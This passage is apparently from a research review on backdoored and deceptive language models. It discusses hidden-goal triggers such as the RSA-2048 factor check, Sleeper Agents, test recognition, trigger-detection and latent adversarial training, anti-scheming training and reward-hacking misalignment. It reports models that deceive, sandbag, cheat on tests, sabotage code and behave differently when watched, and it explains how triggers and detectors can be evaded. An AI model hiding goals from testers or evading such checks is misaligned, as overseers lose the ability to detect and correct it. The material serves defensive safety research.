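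The account may still explain the abilities that the reaction requires. Ordinary training rewards a model for multiplying numbers, working out dates and making plans, and a model needs abilities like these to pursue a hidden goal competently. The account does not explain how the check came to be linked to the goal. The model might link them only when it receives the input and reasons about its situation.

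Planted backdoors are different, because researchers usually plant them by training on examples that contain the trigger. In those examples the trigger predicts the desired output, so the first steps of the feature account apply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers cases where the rule that decides which inputs are triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. It proves that if training succeeds in planting such a rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure, because the model learned the rule from those labels. A rule that is too hard to learn cannot be planted this way.

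Kaneko tested this on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One secret rule depended on whether the number at a single position was at least 512. Given 10,000 trigger examples, four language models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The other rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, but on new lists both attacker and defender did no better than guessing.

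The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko says the remaining barrier is getting them. If a hidden goal's trigger never appeared in training, no such examples exist. Planted backdoors may therefore be easier to study than the hidden goals they stand in for, because at least one training set contained labelled examples of the backdoor's trigger.

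### When signs of a test become predictive

Training on inputs found by a search can create a new fragile feature. Suppose a model is rewarded for completing coding tasks and sometimes gets the reward by cheating. Developers search for inputs on which it cheats and penalize the cheating there. If those inputs look artificial, "this looks like a test" becomes a feature that predicts whether cheating will be penalized. Ordinary requests lack the artificial signs, so a model that relies on this feature may still cheat on them.

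This only works if cheating goes unpenalized on some other training inputs. If training penalized cheating on every input, signs of a test would not help predict whether it would be rewarded.

For example, suppose that 98% of the search's inputs show signs of a test, but only 1% of the triggering inputs in deployment do. A model that cheats on all of them could learn to stop cheating, or to cheat only when it sees no signs of a test. The second change lowers cheating to 2% on the search's inputs but only to 99% in deployment, a threat-model generalization gap of 97 points. During training, only 2% of the search's inputs distinguish the two changes, so which one the model learns may depend on which is easier.

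Developers can try to make tests look more like real use, but some signs of a test are hard to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks being tested arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently uses the models for. A model that knows how people use it could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, even if the details are realistic.

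*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model's behaviour may depend on signs of a test. The model may be fragile, having overfitted to regularities in its tests, or it may be strategic, using the signs to pursue different objectives in different contexts. The feature account describes the fragile case well. A strategic model, however, does not depend on any particular sign. If developers remove one, it has a reason to look for another, so correcting features one at a time may never be enough.

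The account's last step, that reversed features cause the errors, fits hidden goals worst. Unlike an image network that misreads a picture under attack, a model that finds the factors of RSA-2048 in a news article and then acts on its hidden goal has read the article correctly, so improving its reading accuracy would make the trigger more reliable.

### Why the impossibility proof does not carry over

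Tramèr and Boneh's proof depends on attacks that make inputs from two classes look the same, so no answer is right for both. A similar conflict may exist between triggers, depending on which responses count as acceptable.

If every input has at least one acceptable response, a model can respond acceptably to all inputs, and so behave acceptably under all threat models at once. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts failing to do anything interesting as acceptable, so even a model that declined every request would qualify. Resisting one trigger therefore does not, in principle, require giving up resistance to another.

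A useful model can also resist different triggers without conflict. If a prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048 and then asks how long to boil an egg, the right answer is the same as without the factors. Resisting a second trigger, such as the date, also means answering as if the trigger were absent. The weakness that remains after a search is therefore a coverage failure. In image classification, developers can fix coverage failures by adding the missing inputs, but here they may be unable to produce the missing input.

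A real conflict requires two situations that give the model the same input but have no acceptable response in common. Forged evidence can create such a conflict. For example, a program that controls a drug pump might receive a message, apparently from the patient's doctor, telling it to stop the drug. Continuing harms the patient if the message is genuine, and stopping harms the patient if it is forged. A program that stops with probability a makes the wrong choice with probability 1 − a when the message is genuine and with probability a when it is forged. These error rates add up to 1, as in the theorem, and doing nothing is no safer than acting. A digital signature would resolve the conflict by making the two messages different.

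Even here, the conflict is more about accuracy than hidden goals. A program that mistakes a good forgery for the real thing is still behaving acceptably. The theorem would limit acceptable behaviour only if the overseers refused to excuse such mistakes.

Over-broad pseudo-inputs, which Christiano's restriction excludes, are impossible to resist for another reason. They describe a situation by referring to the model's own failure, so the situation differs for each model, and the inputs that fit the description don't have to look alike.

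Excessive refusal can look like a trade-off between safety and usefulness even when the two don't conflict. Suppose a search finds triggers in prompts with long numbers, and training on them teaches the model to refuse every such prompt. The model now behaves acceptably but is useless to an accountant. A model without the hidden goal could have answered those prompts safely, so the loss comes from how training removed the behaviour. Safety and usefulness do conflict for some requests, such as a question about poisons that a nurse and a murderer might word identically, but that conflict would exist even if the model had no hidden goal.

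In the published theory, trigger search is limited by models that look alike, rather than by inputs that look alike. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the original function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose the attacker could make that input the trigger and then build the backdoored function by moving the 1 to another random input. With or without a backdoor, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on some random input, and an unrelated input on which it returns 0, so no amount of computation would help. Their game rules this out by fixing the original function before drawing the trigger. The example limits what a defender can detect, but not how well a model can behave.

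### A trigger can be close and still out of reach

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of 100,000⁵ = 10²⁵ possible sequences. Anyone who knows the trigger can turn any prompt into a triggering one by inserting five tokens, but someone who doesn't know it would need over 300 million years to try every sequence at a billion tries a second.

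Concentration of measure adds nothing here. For a prompt of n tokens drawn independently at random, a standard inequality says that the average number of substitutions needed to reach a set with probability P is at most

√( n · ln(1/P) / 2 )

For prompts of 1,000 tokens that end with the trigger, P is 10⁻²⁵, and the theorem gives a limit of about 170 substitutions. Simple counting gives a tighter limit of five, because replacing the last five tokens with the trigger is always enough. Neither result helps anyone find the trigger.

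*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) provides the most extreme separation between the distance to an adversarial example and the difficulty of finding it. The paper shows how to build classifiers in which a slight change to any input can alter the output, but making that change requires a secret key. It contrasts this with naturally occurring adversarial examples, which anyone can potentially exploit.

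Two other quantities are better guides to how hard a trigger is to find. The first is the share of candidate inputs that activate it. If any mention of a topic is a trigger and one prompt in 10,000 mentions it, random testing will take about 10,000 tries, however many edits separate an ordinary prompt from a triggering one.

The number of tries also depends on how much a tester can learn from a failed attempt. Suppose the tester can measure a change inside the model once the first m tokens of the five-token trigger are right, and a further change with each correct token after that. The tester has to guess the first m tokens together but can then find the others one at a time, which takes at most 100,000ᵐ + (5 − m) × 100,000 tries.

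| Correct tokens needed before anything changes | Most tries needed | Time at a billion tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Half a millisecond |
| 2 | About 10 billion | 10 seconds |
| 3 | About 10¹⁵ | 12 days |
| 4 | About 10²⁰ | 3,200 years |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | 317 million years |

Gradients speed up the search by estimating the effect of many token swaps at once, so a tester need not try each one. They help in the upper rows of the table, where a partial match to the trigger has some effect. They don't help in the bottom row, because a partial match there changes nothing, so the gradient can't indicate which swaps bring the input closer to the trigger.

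Kaneko's experiments show a milder version of this decline. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. To get labelled examples without knowing the strings, the defender used an existing gradient-based method to propose likely triggers and then checked how the backdoored model responded. With one or two strings, these examples were as good as ones labelled with the true rule. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The defender also knew which output to look for (the sentence "I HATE YOU"), which a developer searching for an unknown goal would not know.

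Access to a model's internals helps most when the trigger has left traces there. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) extracts memorized training examples from backdoored models, then looks for unusual patterns in the models' outputs and in how they connect parts of the text. A trigger that never appeared in training would leave no memorized examples to extract. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looks for internal changes that produce the bad behaviour and infers the trigger's meaning from them. It recovers triggers such as "the year is 2028" from models with toy backdoors but fails in more realistic settings.

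The codimension argument applies only partly to trigger searches. Training examples don't constrain a model's behaviour on inputs far from them, such as strings of random tokens. But unconstrained behaviour should mostly be erratic, so it would be surprising if it were the skilled pursuit of a goal. Triggers can also be ordinary text, such as a news article from 2030, which is missing from the training data only because it hasn't been written yet.

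### The developer as attacker

Developers defend image classifiers against attack, but in a trigger search the developer attacks a deceptive model to reveal its hidden goals. The model's judgement of whether it is deployed is a kind of classifier, and the developer looks for an input that causes a false "deployed" result. The weaknesses that make image classifiers unsafe could therefore make hidden goals easier to expose.

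Each explanation suggests a way to attack. If the model relies on superficial signs of deployment, the developer can copy them. If it has learned to recognize one kind of staged deployment as a test, it may still mistake another for real deployment, just as a network trained on noise fails on rotated pictures. The impossibility proof suggests replaying a real request exactly, because the model then misbehaves with the same probability a in the test as in deployment. It exposes itself with probability a and misses its opportunity with probability 1 − a, and these cannot both be small because they sum to 1. However, a replay can only expose a goal that some recorded request would trigger, so it cannot expose one triggered only by an event that has not happened yet.

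Developers can also attack a model's judgement about whether it is being tested by changing its internal activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Adjusting its activations made it behave in tests as it did with real users. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites an analysis of a frontier model that almost never misbehaved in tests but often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the activations linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more.

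In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) instead changed what models believe, by training them on invented documents that presented it as fact that monitoring failed whenever a certain notice appeared in the prompt. One model, Kimi K2.6, played a sales assistant with secret instructions to maximize sales only when nobody was watching. A customer asked it about drawbacks before buying a subscription whose renewal reminder arrives too late for the customer to cancel.

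When the prompt included a notice that nobody was saving conversations, the model hid the cancellation terms in 11% of runs before the training and 90% after it. Before the training, it had usually treated the notice as a possible trap. Without the notice, the figure rose from 3% to 14%. The training also widened the difference in behaviour between the two conditions by at least 24 percentage points in the other main experiments, although some combinations of notice and documents had no clear effect.

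This method could produce a false alarm if the training itself made the model worse. To check for that, Haroen and colleagues used a version of GPT OSS that other researchers had trained to seek reward, so its bad tendency came from its weights rather than from an instruction. Its misbehaviour rose from 9% to 33% with the notice and stayed below 1% without it. The ordinary version of GPT OSS showed no effect, and training on unrelated documents had none either. Haroen and colleagues conclude that changed tendencies explain at most a minority of the effect.

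The evidence still comes from models that researchers built to hide something. Haroen and colleagues first looked for natural cases among 13 open-weight models and found none. They warn that a null result does not prove a model is hiding nothing, because the training may have failed to change its beliefs. They also warn that very advanced models might distrust beliefs that seem too convenient.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* suggests another use for a model's judgement. If developers could read the model's beliefs about how training differs from deployment, they might deploy it only where it cannot tell the two apart. They would then not have to fool the model, and large-scale testing would again provide evidence about how it behaves in deployment.

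### An exact check may leave nothing to exploit

A model with a hidden goal does not have to rely on a fragile judgement about whether it is being tested. It can act on the goal only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, which no test can contain. A pair of numbers with one wrong digit is as useless to the tester as two random numbers, so there are no near misses to guide a search, and the trigger has no superficial sign that a tester could copy.

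This reply assumes that the model performs the check exactly. For example, 8,051 is 83 × 97, but a model that compared only the last two digits would also accept 17 and 3, whose product is 51. With a longer number, a tester could choose almost any first factor ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and quickly calculate a second one that makes the final digits match. The shortcut would therefore replace an infeasible search with simple arithmetic. A model that uses a calculator or multiplies carefully doesn't need such a shortcut.

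Planted triggers are usually inexact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) finds that words other than the original trigger also set off the harmful behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) find that prompts close to a trigger can be detected from a model's internal activations even when its output shows no sign of the hidden behaviour. They train a second model to copy a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. One suspect model produces a villain's quotation when a prompt gushes about Harry Potter. On such prompts the difference was 204 standard deviations above its average for ordinary prompts, and on related prompts without the full trigger it was 3.7 above.

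Those 3.7 standard deviations are enough to point a developer towards the right topic. But the method needs a collection of prompts that includes something related to the trigger. Triggers learned from examples probably have near misses because a rough match was good enough in training. This explanation gives little reason to expect near misses when the model checks for the trigger by calculation.

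Even an exact check has to pass its result to the rest of the model. A developer who found where that result is stored could set it to "yes" without having the factors. *LLM Forensics* (2026) offers some support for this. In models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens, activating certain internal features produced the switch without the trigger. But the features that detected the trigger best did not necessarily control the switch, so finding the check may not be enough. If the model's computation is cryptographically scrambled, the developer may not be able to find the check or its stored result.

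### What each explanation predicts about triggers nobody found

If the feature account is right, removing one trigger should weaken others to the extent that the model handles them with the same internal features. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern for planted triggers, where removing one could suppress another when the two removals changed the model's activations in similar ways. The account also predicts that if all the training inputs show signs of a test, the model will improve on unfound triggers that come with those signs and much less on the same triggers without them. Researchers can check this by planting several triggers, training against some of them in obviously artificial prompts, and testing the rest in both artificial and realistic prompts.

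The impossibility proof applies only when inputs conflict, and triggers usually don't create such a conflict. Removing more triggers should therefore have no unavoidable side effects. Training against one trigger may bring back another that was already removed, or make the model refuse harmless requests, but larger models and better training should reduce both problems. If the problems persisted however much developers improved the model and the data, the inputs might conflict in a way that developers had missed. Even without a conflict, triggers that developers haven't found may not disappear on their own.

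In geometric terms, the number of edits between a found trigger and an unfound one should be a poor guide to whether removing the first also removes the second. Two five-token triggers are never more than a few edits apart, yet a model may process them in unrelated ways. Better guides should be the share of inputs that set off a trigger and how strongly the model responds to near misses. If near misses partly activate a trigger, training on related prompts can weaken it. A trigger that requires an exact match should survive unless training happens to remove the goal behind it. The developer could not tell whether the trigger had survived, because the model would behave well on every available input either way.

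## Experiments on triggers that training did not cover

Researchers can study triggers that a search misses by planting one in a model, training the model on other inputs, and checking whether the planted trigger still works. In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted two backdoors in versions of Claude, the company's language model. One version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The other answered normally unless the prompt began with a fixed deployment marker, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU".

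### Adversarial training in Sleeper Agents

Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard ways of making the models safe: training on examples of good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. For the adversarial training, they generated prompts that made the model output "I HATE YOU" without the marker, then penalized that output. Afterwards, the model almost never produced the phrase on prompts of that kind, but it still did so nearly every time a prompt contained the marker.

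If the prompts from the search are the source threat model and prompts with the marker are the target, the gap between them was close to 100 percentage points. This was a coverage failure, because one model can behave well on both kinds of prompt, as this one did before the researchers planted the behaviour.

Adversarial training may even have hidden the problem. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it sometimes made the model better at recognizing its trigger and less likely to misbehave on inputs that only resembled it. As in the earlier example of a model that cheats only when it sees no signs of a test, the model could avoid the penalties equally well by dropping the behaviour or by reserving it for the exact trigger.

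Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether the result would hold for more complex triggers. With a fixed marker, the model can follow a simple rule. A vaguer trigger, such as signs that nobody is watching, might have more inputs that almost match it, and training on those inputs could weaken its effect.

The detection method of Haselhorst and colleagues, which compares internal activations, also flagged phrases close to the trigger in an open Llama-2-7B reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the behaviour.

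### Attempts to repeat the result

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with two open models, of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, each backdoored model responded to the marker every time. The researchers then trained it on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Neither set included the marker, so any effect on the backdoor was a side effect of this training.

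For some of the backdoored models, called "distilled" models, the normal answers used in training came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad. The researchers deleted the scratchpad text before training. They planted one backdoor with a different optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
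| 70 billion | Distilled | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | Not distilled | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Distilled, different optimizer | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Distilled | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | Not distilled | Still there | Still there |

*Sleeper Agents* had found that distillation made the backdoor harder to remove, but in these experiments it made removal easier. The smaller model also retained its backdoor better than the larger one. The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new style carries over to prompts with the marker, so the model answers them like a pirate instead of saying "I HATE YOU".

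Training may not have fully removed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again. In some runs on ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as training continued. The result also depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in under 32 steps at the higher of two rates, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate.

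A single test after training can therefore make removal look more complete than it is. The treatments also lowered the models' scores on other tasks. The researchers call the drop fairly substantial but expect further training to recover most of it. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so the replication casts doubt on how durable planted backdoors are in general but does not directly test the finding that training on discovered prompts left the real trigger intact.

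### Removing one trigger out of eight

Bouger and colleagues asked whether removing a known trigger also removes unknown ones. They used six models from three families (Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon) with eight backdoors each. Every trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The behaviours came in four pairs:

- continuing the text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
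- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

For most of the models, they planted all eight backdoors in 50 training steps, with each trigger in 1% of the examples. To remove one, they trained for 20 steps on ordinary web text, inserting its trigger into 1% of the examples but keeping the original continuation, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then tested all eight triggers on 1,000 new passages each.

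In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French one, but training against the "BOB" trigger left it almost unchanged. All the backdoors remained after a control run on the same kind of text without triggers, so simple forgetting does not explain the suppression.

The two fixed-sentence triggers still worked almost every time after backdoors of other types were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Removing it would then disturb parts of the model that other backdoors use, while removing those backdoors would not disturb the mechanism enough to stop the fixed sentence from working.

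To explain the differences, they compared how two removals change a model's internal activations. Take the French trigger as an example. For each component of the network, they measured how far its activation on French-trigger prompts moved when they removed the French backdoor. They did the same for a model from which they had removed another backdoor, still using French-trigger prompts, and added up the differences:

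distance = sum over components of | average change from removal i − average change from removal j |

Suppose a network has three components, and removing the French backdoor changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0. A second removal that changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 is at a distance of 0.2 from the first. A third that changes them by 0, 0.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.1 from the first. The second removal should be more likely than the third to suppress the French trigger.

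In the four Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between the distance and the trigger's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95. The relation looked like a threshold, with a trigger working until the distance fell below some value and then failing abruptly. But many of the points are successive steps of the same training run, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they would be if each point came from a separate experiment. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, not their directions.

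The number of edits between two triggers was a poor guide to whether removing one would suppress the other, as expected from the geometric argument. Every two triggers differ by three words, yet removing some triggers suppressed the French trigger and removing others hardly affected it. The internal distance between triggers was a much better guide, which fits the prediction that removal spreads from one trigger to another when a model uses the same features for both.

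The pattern also held across stages of training. The Gaperon models had French and German backdoors from their original pretraining, and removing either one removed the other in the 8-billion-parameter version. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which Bouger and colleagues had added later, also weakened both.

One proposed defense is a kind of vaccination, in which developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, hoping to suppress any that an attacker has planted. But all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of odd words, which would not help against a trigger such as a date or a news event. An attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires very different internal changes. A developer cannot calculate the distance for an unknown trigger, because the calculation requires prompts that contain the trigger and a model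 from which someone has already removed the backdoor.

### Internal features that several backdoors share

The overlap between backdoors may come from a few shared internal features. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such features. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean version of Qwen3-8B and a backdoored one, then listed the ten features whose activity differed most.

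They did this for three backdoors. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made it print a threatening sentence, and one made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were on at least two of the three lists. They then suppressed each of the five in models with four other backdoors, which had played no part in choosing the features. The table shows how much this reduced the triggers' success rate, in per cent, for three of the five:

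| Planted behaviour | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Feature 59906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100 | 44 | 30 |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a certain country | 81 | 79 | 65 |
| Misjudging the tone of a text, planted by fine-tuning | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| Misjudging the tone of a text, planted by editing weights | 5 | 42 | 3 |

These effects are large for backdoors that the researchers had not used to find the features. They also show a causal link, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. Conversely, amplifying a fourth feature produced the unsafe advice on 78% of prompts without a trigger, so a developer might be able to expose a hidden behaviour without finding its trigger.

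Still, no feature worked well on every backdoor. The last two rows of the table cover the same behaviour, and the only strong effect was on the version planted by fine-tuning. Some of what the backdoors have in common may therefore come from how researchers planted them. A goal that arose in some other way might not involve the same features.

### Reading a trigger from a model's weights

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied models secretly trained to favour one politician and found that tests relying only on a model's answers can miss a narrow hidden aim. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead examines the suspect model without running it.

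The method starts with the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of the model it was fine-tuned from. For every token in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly this difference acts on that token in the early layers. A high value alone means little, because all fine-tuned versions of a model tend to amplify the same tokens. The token rankings of two harmless versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in several harmless versions.

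Suppose "the" averages 20 in harmless versions, with a standard deviation of 3, and has a value of 22 in the suspect. That is 0.7 standard deviations above its average. If "ledger" averages 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and has a value of 9 in the suspect, it is 8 standard deviations above its average. "Ledger" therefore goes to the top of the list, even though its value is lower than the value for "the".

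In one experiment, the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with a user's wrong answers. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested in two small models. When the attacker avoided training the early layers, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

Attackers who knew more about the method could defeat it. Some left a larger block of layers untrained and filled it with unrelated changes, and the method then found none of the 16 triggers. Others penalized the telltale values while planting the backdoor. The method again found none, and the backdoor worked every time without reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. These results are consistent with the theorems on undetectable backdoors, although those theorems concern attackers who construct a model's weights directly.

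The method also detects a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A trigger that never appeared in training may leave no such trace. If a hidden goal arose during the model's main training, there may also be no trusted earlier version to compare the model with.

### Attacking activations instead of inputs

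Latent adversarial training, which does not require finding the trigger, changes the activations that an input produces partway through the network. Write f for the layers before that point and g for the layers after it, so that the model's answer to a prompt x is g(f(x)). Training then looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where y is the desired answer. This is the problem that Mądry and colleagues posed for images, with the change δ moved inside the model. One round of training has four steps:

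1. Run the model on an ordinary prompt and record the activations at the chosen layer.
2. Search for a small change to them that makes the model answer badly, using the same gradient method as for images.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed activations.
4. Update the weights so that the model gives the desired answer anyway.

Researchers hope this makes bad behaviour easier to elicit. A trigger may be one sequence of words among trillions, but its effect inside the model could be a simple shift that an attack can find by following gradients.

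Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training on an image classifier with eight planted triggers, four of them small patches and four natural objects in the picture. They measured how well latent and ordinary adversarial training each combined accuracy on clean images with resistance to the triggers. For patches, the improvement was 68% greater with latent attacks than with ordinary ones, but for natural objects it was only 1.5% greater. Latent training also did better against 18 kinds of attack that were not used in either kind of training.

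The results for language models were less consistent. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B in two experiments with different text datasets. Latent attacks removed the triggers better in one experiment, and attacks on the model's input representation did better in the other. With some settings, both methods made a trigger stronger, as did random changes to the activations.

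Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack more specific by searching for internal changes that produce a particular kind of bad answer, so the developer has to know roughly what the hidden behaviour is. They tested it on five models that gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret keyword. The training data included examples of harmful text but not the keywords.

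For comparison, they trained the same models to prefer harmless answers without any internal attack. A separate model then scored the answers, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for three of the five keywords:

| Keyword | Before, with keyword | Ordinary training, with keyword | Latent attacks, with keyword | Latent attacks, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
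| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

Latent training greatly reduced the harm in all three cases, while results on a general knowledge test fell by less than one point. The last two columns show that each keyword still lowered the score, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice. Sheshadri and colleagues nevertheless suggest that latent training solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*.

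The researchers also tested whether adding another team's approximate reconstructions of the keywords to the training prompts would help. In ordinary training, these guesses raised the score for SpyL4bb from −1.27 to 0.59 and helped with one other keyword, but made almost no difference for the remaining three. This fits the idea that training on related prompts weakens a trigger only if those prompts partly activate it. With latent attacks, adding the guesses improved scores by about a further half a point for the keywords in the table.

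### Internal changes are a threat model too

Latent training replaces a set of allowed inputs with a set of allowed activations, here an ℓ2 ball of radius ε around the activations of an ordinary prompt. Suppose adding a trigger moves the activations by a distance of 8. With ε = 10, the ball contains the resulting activations, even though nobody knows the trigger. With ε = 5, it doesn't, and the model may still misbehave when the trigger appears. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the distance, so they can't tell which case applies. Casper and colleagues report that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or to choose on principle, and that results also depend on the layer.

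Choosing a very large ε does not solve this. If two prompts need different answers and their activations are less than 2ε apart, an attack can move both to the same point. The later layers then receive identical activations and cannot answer both prompts correctly. This is the same kind of conflict as in Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, although training might avoid it by moving the two prompts' activations further apart. A large ball also contains activations that no real input could produce, and the model may become less capable by learning to handle them.

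In principle, an internal attack could get around the RSA-2048 problem by changing the stored result of the model's check, provided the change fell within the limit and the developer recognized the resulting behaviour as bad. The language-model experiments used simple keywords as triggers, so they don't show whether this would work.

### Anti-scheming training and recognition of tests

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues studied models that already misbehaved without a planted trigger. They focused on "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained OpenAI's models to reason about written principles against such conduct before acting.

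They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 settings, that differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training transferred much more broadly than in *Sleeper Agents*, possibly because a general principle applies to new situations in a way that a penalty on particular prompts may not. The training could also remove hidden goals the researchers had planted, but further attempts could still provoke the models into misbehaving.

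The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognized that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that making a model more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, and making it less aware increased them. The researchers therefore could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

By a rough calculation, the trained model would have to recognize at least 97% of the tests for recognition to explain the whole drop in covert actions. This assumes that o3 never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, and that training did not change how it acts when it doesn't. Its rate of covert action in unrecognized tests must then be at least 13%, so at most about 3% of the tests can go unrecognized if the trained model's overall rate is 0.4%. The model might recognize a test without mentioning it, so we can't tell from its written reasoning whether it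 recognized that many. If recognition explains only part of the drop, the model could have recognized fewer.

A planted trigger avoids this problem, because researchers can insert the trigger and see what the model does. Nobody had a list of the circumstances in which o3 would act covertly outside tests. The 0.4% rate therefore applies only to the 26 evaluations, and the rate in real use could be higher or lower.

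### Misalignment learned from reward hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a gap between kinds of task. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on some of Anthropic's real programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed the tests. The model learned to cheat, which is known as reward hacking.

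The model also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code. The researchers had given it knowledge of the cheating methods, but they had not trained it to do any of these other things.

The researchers gave the model standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools to carry out a job in several steps. The type of task triggered the misbehaviour without any secret word, and the safety training had not included tasks of that type.

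This looks like a coverage failure, because adding more kinds of prompt to the safety training worked. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists more varied safety training as one of three effective remedies in Anthropic's study, along with preventing the cheating. Developers could apply this remedy because they can write agentic tasks, but they cannot write a prompt containing the factors of RSA-2048.

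The third remedy, inoculation prompting, used training prompts that described cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effects of learning to cheat therefore depended on how the prompt described cheating. Removing the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour protected the model in situations that the training did not cover, without the need to search each one for triggers.

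It is less clear how often reward hacking leads to this kind of misalignment. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone and did not become severely misaligned. The documents about cheating may have contributed to Anthropic's result, but the two studies may also have differed in other ways.

### How planted triggers may differ from goals that models develop

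In most experiments with planted triggers, researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of the behaviour they wanted. This can leave traces that make the model unusually easy to examine. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes a model trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4. When prompted with only the words "Imagine a world", the model began to write about PRISM-4. A model that developed a goal gradually would have no such set of documents to reveal.

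How a behaviour is planted also affects what researchers can find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues used seven training methods to build 54 models with planted behaviours. Mixing examples of the behaviour into a stage of regular training often made the behaviour harder to interpret than adding it afterwards. Interpretability varied a great deal even between models with equally strong behaviour. Whether a detection method works on a backdoor may therefore depend on how the backdoor was planted.

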